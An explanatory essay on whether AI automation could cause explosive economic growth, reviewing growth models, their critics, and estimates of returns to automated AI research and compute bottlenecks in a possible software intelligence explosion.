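If a fully automated economy doubled its machines, in both factories and laboratories, its output would double even without new inventions. The extra research would also improve technology. Estimates from US data, which allow for ideas getting harder to find, imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Output would therefore eventually reach about 2.5 times its original level, and the next doubling would take less time. Economists call this more-than-proportional rise in output increasing returns to scale, and it makes growth accelerate.

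The argument still holds if doubling the machines doesn't quite double output. If output is proportional to *K*^*β*, growth accelerates whenever *β* is above 0.68. At exactly 0.68, doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.6 and better technology multiplies it by another 1.25, so output doubles.

The condition shows which way growth will go in the long run, but not how soon. Jones and Tonetti's simulations illustrate that a feedback loop strong enough to make growth explode can still take decades to do so.

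Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no inventions at all. They consider AI workers that are each as productive as an average American, and ask how cheap these workers must be for growth to exceed 30%. With an investment share *s*, the answer is

cost of building one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7).

The model uses an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would take about $15,000 of computing hardware to match. At that price, an ordinary investment rate of 20% of output is enough for 30% growth, because a $15,000 machine replaces someone who produces several times that much in a year. Delays of a few years in building the machines lower the growth rate only slightly.

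The $15,000 cost of building an AI worker is the weak point, because it assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes a robot body. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, says that the computing needs and the cost of robots are very uncertain, and that a rush to buy chips could raise their price. If an AI worker cost $50,000 to build, the economy would have to invest 46% of its output to grow by more than 30%.

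A third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would cause a temporary surge in growth, as weak-link models also allow.

Erdil and Besiroglu then review nine objections, including regulation, inputs that are hard to expand, people's preference for human-made goods, the difficulty of aligning AI, and slow automation. They conclude that none rules out explosive growth, and complain that critics rarely estimate how much a bottleneck would slow growth. They still warn against high confidence in their conclusion, partly because predicting explosive growth means using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

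### Growth before full automation

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked on that review, later built a larger model called GATE. In it, investors divide their money between computing power and ordinary capital. Some of the computing power trains better AI, which can do more tasks, and the rest runs AI workers on the tasks already automated. The extra output pays for more chips and for research on hardware and software. The model also makes it costly to expand the stock of chips or other capital too quickly (*GATE*, 2025).

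In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. The two had expected the tasks still done by humans to hold growth back more.

GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti used in their simulations. Potlogea and Ho find that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent fast growth either. But a one-time rise in output can produce 20% growth for a while. In an economy that runs on labor alone, with an elasticity of 0.6 and workers free to change jobs, even unlimited AI labor on 30% of tasks would raise output only about 2.5 times, which takes five years at 20% growth. After that, growth depends on automating more tasks, so fast growth under strict bottlenecks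 mostly reflects how quickly automation happens in the model.

The default run also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They therefore tried adding three assumptions that slow the predicted growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

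GATE's biggest failure is its estimate that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest at the time, was a $500 billion commitment. The estimate is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth an enormous upfront investment. Subtracting some of the benefits that AI companies can't capture barely changes the figure. Adding uncertainty for investors lowers it to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

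Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause of the gap, and they take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as likely that investors know about obstacles the model leaves out. The model doesn't account for slow diffusion or explicitly model robotics. On the other hand, it also leaves out general TFP growth and can't represent a software intelligence explosion. The simulations show that remaining human tasks don't automatically prevent fast growth, but they are poor evidence about when it will happen.

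### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas have no quarrel with the theory. They note that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%, and they produce an explosion themselves from the Solow model, the textbook model of saving and capital that economists teach to undergraduates. Their objection is that such results rest on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold within the next 10–15 years:

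1. Automation is fast and spreads across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

The five assumptions aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate most of the economy could probably do a lot of research too. If each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the 17% expected if they were independent. The fifth also isn't strictly necessary. The worked example reaches 35% growth with no technical progress, and so does the calculation with $15,000 AI workers. The fifth assumption matters more for the date than for the growth rate, because nobody can build such workers today, and people who expect them by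 2035 usually expect AI research to deliver them.

Data could settle some of these questions much better than others. How many tasks companies have automated is an empirical question, but the data are poor. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and Trammell, includes the complaint that O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each job, is rarely updated and of very low quality. Better surveys could fix this fairly quickly.

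Investment is already easy to track. If a country still invests 20% of its output and its capital is still worth more than two years of output, explosive growth from copying machines isn't about to start. At least one of these numbers would have to change a lot first, which makes them a better early warning than GDP.

Demand for the output is harder to predict. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes a "demand collapse", in which workers lose their wages while the owners of the machines already have everything they want. Companies can't sell more, so they stop investing, and output falls even though the machines could produce more. This requires owners who neither want to consume more nor have any use for more machines. Trammell and Korinek find that under standard assumptions about saving, investment doesn't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating.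 Governments could also tax the owners and give money to everyone else. Data on how rich people spend would help predict demand, but no data can settle what future governments will do.

The assumption about cyberattacks seems the least important for growth. To reduce growth from 30% to 10% in one year, attacks would have to destroy about 15% of that year's output, and they would have to destroy a larger share each year to keep growth at 10%. A smaller number of serious attacks could still delay automation by making companies slower to trust AI. Governments and insurers can count past losses, but a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one.

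The fifth assumption depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, which researchers have tried to estimate. Moll is confident that the five assumptions won't all hold soon, and has bet $40,000 at odds of 4 to 1, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

### Spending on people

The second assumption could keep GDP growth low even if machines were better than people at everything. Some services are valuable because a person provides them. Trammell and Korinek suggest childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as possible examples. They also point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, although cars and motorboats replaced them for most purposes long ago.

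Spending on human services would slow GDP growth just as nursing slows the hospital's. Suppose machine-made goods grow 35% a year and human services grow 1%. If people split their spending equally between the two, GDP grows 18%. If they spend 90% on human services, GDP grows only about 4%, even though machine-made goods still grow 35%.

According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, this shift happens if the value of an additional machine-made good falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles. A tenth pair of shoes, for example, is worth much less to most people than a first. If machine-made goods as a whole are like this, people eventually spend nearly all their income on things like live music. Standard models miss this possibility because they combine everything into a single good called "output".

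There is some evidence for such a shift. Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy* reports that US consumer spending on services rose from 25% of GDP in 1950 to 45% just before Covid-19, while spending on goods fell from 40% to 25%. Velikov's *What Will Be Scarce?* summarizes Imas's argument that people want some things partly because others can't have them. In an art experiment by Imas and Mandel, the extra value of exclusivity disappeared when AI was involved in making the art. Velikov also cites research finding that rising incomes matter about three times as much as changing prices in moving spending between sectors.

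The services figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They include phone contracts, insurance and rent, which most customers would happily buy from a machine. The 20-point shift also took about 70 years. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who make this objection aren't really imagining AI that can flexibly replace a person across a wide range of work. An AI tutor that children love and learn from twice as fast might win over parents who now insist on a human.

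This kind of demand could therefore limit growth a lot in the long run, but it is unlikely to keep growth low in the first years after full automation. Nobody has good estimates of the demand elasticities needed to tell how much it would limit growth. Economists could measure how people's spending changes today as they get richer, but a world ten times richer would have goods that don't exist yet.

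Machines could also make more machines without human labor while consumer goods still need people. Suppose capital gets a constant third of the income from making consumer goods. If the stock of machines grows 35% a year, consumption grows about 12% a year. If people are harder to replace than that constant share implies, consumption growth stays close to the growth rate of people's productivity.

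### Land, energy and regulation

Robots need land, metals and electricity, and a shortage of any of these could eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. Less than 5% of income goes to owners of natural resources, and that share isn't noticeably rising. Sunlight also brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

They then work out a middle case, in which resources slow growth without stopping it. If land's share of income stays at 5%, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress (1/0.05). Before automation, with capital's share at a third, growth is 1.5 times that rate. If technology improves 1% a year, automation would therefore raise annual growth from 1.5% to 20%.

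However, the economy can take a very long time to reach its long-run growth rate. The economy in the first worked example invests 20% of its output and has capital worth 2.5 years of output. After full automation with a 5% land share, its growth starts at about 4% and reaches only about 7% after 50 years and 11% after a century. Initial growth is much higher if the machines are very productive from the beginning. The 5% share also comes from today's economy, so it is weak evidence about land's share in an economy a hundred times larger. Energy could limit growth much sooner because power plants take years to build, which makes adding each new AI worker slower and more expensive.

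Regulation could hold growth back more directly. Erdil and Besiroglu think restrictions on developing and using AI could prevent explosive growth, but that this would probably take lasting cooperation between governments worldwide, because any country that didn't restrict AI could become much richer and training AI keeps getting cheaper.

That is a good reply to the idea of a worldwide ban, but it is less convincing against ordinary rules that each country makes for its own reasons. A law requiring a human nurse on every ward makes nursing a weak link again, even if a robot could do the job. Such laws could slow every country down without any coordination between them. Countries might repeal them after seeing a neighbor get rich, but voters who depend on the protected jobs would have a strong reason to resist.

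### Do the results depend on exact numbers?

With a 5% share for land, doubling the machines no longer quite doubles output. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that explosive forecasts depend on this kind of detail. If output is proportional to *K*^*β*, capital accumulation eventually stops producing growth when *β* is slightly below 1, but output becomes infinite when *β* is slightly above 1. Economists call such a result a knife edge, and they distrust it because nobody can measure *β* that precisely.

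The next table starts with the 35% economy and shows how fast the stock of machines is growing when it reaches 10 and 100 times its initial size, if technology stays fixed.

| *β* | At the start | At 10 times as many machines | At 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.33 | 35% | 4% | never reached |

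Whether *β* is 0.95 or 1.05 makes an enormous difference in the distant future but little difference to the first hundredfold increase, which takes roughly 15 years. Predicting an economic upheaval doesn't require knowing *β* exactly, but it does matter whether *β* is closer to 0.8 or to 1. There is no data from an automated economy to settle that.

Adding research to the model weakens the objection further, because Erdil and Besiroglu then need only a *β* above 0.68. The essay replies that this threshold is based on the past return on research, which would probably fall towards zero in an economy crowded with AI researchers. The return could fall, but the estimate already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the critic has to explain why finding them would suddenly get much harder.

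### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The models above mostly describe what happens at or near full automation. For the next few years, the most detailed published numbers come from Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic, who modeled several scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In their model, AI automates only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and robotics does not progress rapidly.

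| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
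| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14% of tasks and people using it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. In the extreme scenario, that share grows more than 20-fold in three and a half years. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

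The other big assumption is about capital. In the extreme scenario, AI raises TFP by 13% but GDP by 32%, mostly because the US has 56% more capital. The model starts with capital worth 3.5 years of output, so the additional capital is worth about two years of output. To build it by 2030, the US would have to invest an extra half of its output every year. The model includes no test of whether this is feasible, because the amount of capital comes from a supply curve instead of from adding up investment year by year.

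Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their supply curve provides more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would. They argue that this is reasonable because most of the new capital is computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. According to The State of AI, halving the responsiveness of capital supply cuts the extreme scenario's GDP gain from 32% to 21% and leaves average wages 9% lower than without AI, instead of nearly 10% higher.

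The 15.4% growth rate also couldn't last on these assumptions. Cognitive work makes up about 62% of employment, and once it was automated, there would be no new tasks for AI unless robots took over physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave robotics out.

They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI. Feeding the median answers into the model gave results close to the substantial scenario, in which growth averages roughly 3.6% a year over 2025–2029. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4%. The two surveys used different people and questions, but the gap suggests that many people don't connect their expectations about AI with their expectations about the economy.

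The scenarios probably understate AI's effect on research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. The model also can't produce an intelligence explosion, because each scenario sets in advance how much AI improves, and discoveries made with AI don't speed up that improvement. Korinek and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound.

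## Theory of automated AI research and its diminishing returns

Anthropic's model leaves out the process that alignment researchers worry about most, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it in two steps. Better AI systems get more research done, as if a laboratory had hired more researchers, and that research then produces still better AI systems. If AI does all of the research and the improvements are in software, the laboratory doesn't have to hire anyone or wait for new chips between rounds of improvement.

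*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, yet computers improved for decades without an explosion. The effect of a feedback loop therefore depends on whether each improvement shortens or lengthens the time until the next one.

### Yudkowsky's reactor

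Yudkowsky posed the question this way in 2013, using a nuclear reactor as an illustration. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

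Fermi could predict this because he understood uranium atoms. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so Yudkowsky hoped only to learn whether the equivalent number for an AI that improves AI is well below 1, slightly above it or far above it. He sketched what each case would look like.

If returns are low, AI research stalls as the easy discoveries run out, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than a single copy. If returns are slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, a view that Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson. No single AI matters much in this case, because billions of people and many other machines also contribute. If returns are high, one system improves itself so quickly that no one else can keep up.

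Yudkowsky bases his argument for high returns partly on evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to find. This is weak evidence about AI research, because engineers don't search by random mutation as evolution does, and Yudkowsky himself called this summary of the argument "incredibly oversimplified." He also points out that humans have never been able to use their inventions to redesign their own brains, while an AI could redesign its software. That is a good reason to expect AI progress to differ from human history.

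He wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as a formula that historical data could contradict. Economists already had such a formula, the idea production function.

### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. They also found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

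An explosion is still possible even though a researcher today contributes much less to the growth of chip density than one in 1971 did. An automated laboratory gets more researchers as its technology improves, so we should compare the growth of the technology with the growth of research effort. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold over 43 years, which is about four doublings of effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If better chips had automatically produced more chip researchers in the same proportion, progress would have accelerated enormously.

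In the economy as a whole, by contrast, doubling research effort raises productivity by only 25%, or about a third of a doubling. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but the economy is far below the threshold for acceleration, while the other case is far above it. Whether AI software resembles the economy or the other case is therefore an empirical question.

### The condition for acceleration

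*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates diminishing returns to AI research with a toy model. A computer runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even as the number of researchers grows. If the second doubling instead requires only three papers and the third requires 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling still requires more papers than the last, but the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers required. If this pattern continues, software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

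The general version has three steps.

1. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a given computer can run, and let *R* be total research effort. The idea production function is

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

This is the equation Kremer used, with *β* in place of 1 − *φ*. A higher *β* means that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as software gets better.

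2. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. *R* is then proportional to *A*.

3. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*).

Growth accelerates if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can try to estimate it from the period when people did the research. The claim that progress will fizzle is much stronger than the claim that "ideas get harder to find", because it requires *β* to be above *λ* rather than just above zero.

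Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, so *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 7%, and the next doubling takes about 93% as long. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to about 15 times the first one. If *β* is 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling cuts the growth rate by 10%. The next table shows how long software would take to improve by various amounts if the first doubling took one month.

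| Improvement in software | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 4.4 months | 5 months | 6.2 months |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 1 million times | 11 months | 20 months | 5.3 years |
| 1 billion times | 13 months | 2.5 years | 16 years |
| Infinite | 15 months | never | never |

Software improves a thousandfold within a year and a half in every column. At this stage, the speed of the first doubling matters more than whether *r* is above or below 1, although that threshold does separate two completely different futures in the long run. Eth and Davidson make a similar point with their own numbers. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which roughly matches their estimate of the recent pace from software and hardware combined. In this scenario, however, the AI would already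 be as good as human researchers at the start of that year.

Their version ignores duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting *λ* to 1. This makes acceleration sharper when *r* is above 1. With *r* at 3, successive doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Why real progress would stop short of infinity

Software running on a fixed set of chips cannot improve forever, because the chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero. An explosion would therefore be the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

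The distance to the limit matters a lot. Eth and Davidson think the limit is unlikely to be just above human level, because humans were only the first animals intelligent enough to do science. They also compare the computing used to train AI with a rough estimate of what a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years. The largest AI training runs were already close to 10²⁶ operations when they wrote. If the brain estimate is right, matching human learning efficiency would by itself make AI training a hundred times more efficient, although a brain also starts with whatever evolution built into it.

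The time each round of the feedback loop takes could stop the series much earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time. If every new system takes at least a month to train, software can't reach infinity in a finite number of months, however large each improvement is. The doubling times in the table can shrink towards zero only if the generation time does too. Generation time also limited growth in Yudkowsky's reactor example. Fermi's pile took two minutes to double only because 0.6% of its neutrons were released after a delay. With the same *k* but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

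Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, software might go from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the third, with the number of zeros doubling each year. The usual equation can't produce this path because economists assume that returns follow a power law. Ord's objection makes a literal singularity less likely, but it does less to rule out rapid growth in the early months. With *r* at 1.2, the tenth doubling in the table still takes 16 days, so a laboratory would need only moderately faster training to get a thousandfold improvement.

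A deeper problem is that *A* counts how many AI researchers a computer can run but doesn't directly measure their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Eth and Davidson account for ability by counting an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling efficiency would. That keeps the equation consistent, but it is difficult to measure how much efficiency a gain in ability is worth. Ord calls the basic model an "efficiency explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. Both criticisms may be right, since extra copies of a mediocre researcher are probably worth less than the model implies and better researchers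 could be worth far more.

### Would it happen, and how big would it be?

Eth and Davidson argue that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it as AI researchers, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first systems able to do all AI research might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But software gets more efficient quickly, so this limitation wouldn't last long. They guess that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to a month or two.

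Whether progress then accelerates depends on *r*. Their best guess is that *r* is roughly 1 to 4, before accounting for the fixed supply of chips for experiments. They treat this as evidence that an explosion is plausible rather than as proof. The data behind such estimates are rough, and nobody has measured *r* in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives odds for three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. The odds do not account for human decisions to slow AI progress.

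| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software only | about 50% |
| Chip technology only | about 65% |
| Chip production only | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

The combined odds are higher because the *r* values of the loops add up. Two loops with an *r* of 0.6 would each slow down alone but accelerate together. These figures are judgments by people who find the idea plausible, in what they call a rough research note. The estimate for chip technology shows how much judgment is involved. They start with an *r* of 5, reduce it to 3 because research labor is only part of the cost of developing chips, double it to 6 because more computing also allows smarter AI, and then reduce it to 4 because the easy discoveries are running out. The result is still well above 1, so the adjustments would have to be badly wrong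 to change the conclusion, while smaller errors could change it for the software loop.

A software explosion could also happen but be small. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from better software and more computing combined.

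They used ranges for three main inputs:

- Software progress right after full automation is 2 to 32 times as fast as before.
- *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of recent progress before it gets close to its limits.

If software has supplied about half of recent AI progress, software progress has to run six times as fast for a year to deliver three years' worth of overall progress by itself. A laboratory that starts out eight times as fast, the middle of the first range, can do this with *r* at 1 and no acceleration. Ten years' worth requires an average of 20 times the old speed, which takes either a very fast start or strong acceleration, and the limits also have to be far enough away. So the 60% depends heavily on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, while *r* matters more for the 20%. The probabilities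 are no more reliable than the three inputs, which are all educated guesses.

All of these forecasts are about AI capability, not economic output.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, who come from both camps, connect the software loop to economic output in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, research in one sector can make research in others more productive. Better software helps chip designers, and better chips let software researchers run more AI. They call this a technological feedback loop. In the economic feedback loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

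A simplified version of the condition, which leaves out ordinary machines and technical progress outside computing, shows how the parts fit together. Its numbers therefore differ slightly from the paper's. The size of the AI workforce depends on how good the software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much people spend on computing. Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%.

1. If AI does a share *s* of software research, software eventually improves by *s* × *r*%, using the *r* for software.
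2. If it does the same share of chip research, a dollar eventually buys *s* × *r*% more computing, using the *r* for chips.
3. If it does the same share of the work in producing goods and services, output rises by *s* times labor's share of income, and spending on computing rises with it.

If these add up to more than 1%, the original increase produces a larger one, and growth accelerates. With *r* at 1.2 for software and 5 for chips, and labor receiving 60% of income, the total is 6.8 × *s*, so growth becomes explosive once AI does about 15% of the work everywhere.

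The paper's own threshold is 13%, as the four explain in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, so the last few percentage points before the threshold make an enormous difference. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In the simplified version, this is because chips have an *r* of 5, while ordinary production contributes only labor's share of income.

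In the most quoted result, a simulation based on recent trends in AI, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified version, full automation of software contributes 1.2, chips add 0.25 and ordinary production adds 0.03, for a total of 1.48. Even if the *r* for software were only 0.8, the total would be 1.08, still above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. A little automation elsewhere could therefore lead to explosive growth even if the software feedback loop would die out by itself. That weakens a common reply to Eth and Davidson, that *r* may turn out to be slightly below 1.

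Davidson and colleagues warn, however, that if the feedback is only just above the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge, as it would with a total of 1.08. They describe their results as "a statement about possibility."

### Bottlenecks in research

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both assume that the task elasticity is 1, so that no task is a weak link. Each doubling of the AI workers on the same few tasks then raises output by the same proportion. Few economists believe this assumption holds for production, and there is good reason to doubt that it holds for research.

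Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Aghion and Chad Jones, applies the weak-link argument to laboratories in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of research tasks it can do and on how well it does them.

Suppose a research project is a series of steps that all take time. If AI makes half of the work instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and making the AI better at that half doesn't shorten it further. Automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold speedup, and automating 99% allows a hundredfold one. Most of the gain comes at the end, which helps explain how people can disagree so strongly about the same AI. A system that does 80% of a researcher's job makes projects at most five times as fast, and it is hard to tell from that whether automating the last 20% will take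 two years or twenty.

Eth and Davidson use the same arithmetic to argue that research could speed up a lot before full automation. Once AI does 95% of the tasks, human researchers can spend all their time on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much effort as before. With *λ* at 0.6, that makes research about six times as fast, which would already cut the doubling time for software from six months to one month. But the fixed supply of human effort would still limit progress, and better software couldn't increase it, so the series of ever shorter doublings wouldn't start.

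Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The required speed depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5 throughout the economy and AI does tasks that make up 13% of costs, a tenfold increase in the AI workforce makes those tasks so cheap that they account for only about 1.5% of costs. Adding more AI workers then hardly helps. AI would have to take over tasks worth roughly another 12% of costs to restore the feedback to its original strength.

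The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so it grows tenfold in about two years. At that pace, AI would have to take over tasks worth about 6% of costs every year, and more if software is also improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, in the past, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in a typical year. So although the reply to the bottleneck objection is mathematically correct, it requires automation across the whole economy at several times the historical rate.

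The requirement is easier to meet inside an AI laboratory, where nearly all the work happens on computers. AI could plausibly take over every human task there long before it can do every job in the economy, which would remove the human bottleneck in software research. Computing power would still be scarce, because researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed. If experiments are an essential input to research, an *r* above 1 isn't enough, because adding more AI researchers wouldn't add chips for their experiments.

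## Estimates of research returns and compute bottlenecks

Whether a fixed supply of chips would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the **compute-labor elasticity**, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power in AI research. Researchers can save computing power by designing experiments carefully and skipping unpromising ones. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can keep compensating for missing chips, but if it is below 1, the chip supply eventually limits research effort, however many researchers there are.

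Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives how large *r*, the returns to software research, must be for an explosion at each elasticity. With an elasticity above 1, *r* must exceed 1, as before. With an elasticity of exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 divided by labor's share of research costs, so if labor accounts for a third of costs, *r* must be above 3. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

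An elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a big speedup. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive machines also applies when research labor is the unlimited input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. If labor's share is a third, unlimited AI researchers would multiply total research effort by 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 38 at 0.9.

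### Estimating the elasticity from four companies

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014–2024. The data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They priced computing power at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

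Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of chips and researchers for the research they want to do. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, companies use more of it per researcher, and the size of this response reveals the elasticity *ε*:

ln(computing power per researcher) = constant + *ε* × ln(wage / price of computing power).

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when computing got 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per researcher. That would make computing and researchers strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

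A test on a small model may reveal little about how a method works in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the scale of their company's largest models. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured research computing by the number of such experiments it could support, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

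The same behavior can support both results. Suppose computing gets 10 times cheaper while wages and the number of researchers stay the same, and a company responds by using 400 times as much computing for research. That implies an elasticity of 2.6. But suppose the company's largest model has also grown, so that a full-scale experiment needs 400 times as much computing. The company can then run only as many of these experiments as before, and each one costs 40 times as much. Because the company hasn't replaced any experiments with researchers despite the higher price, the implied elasticity is zero.

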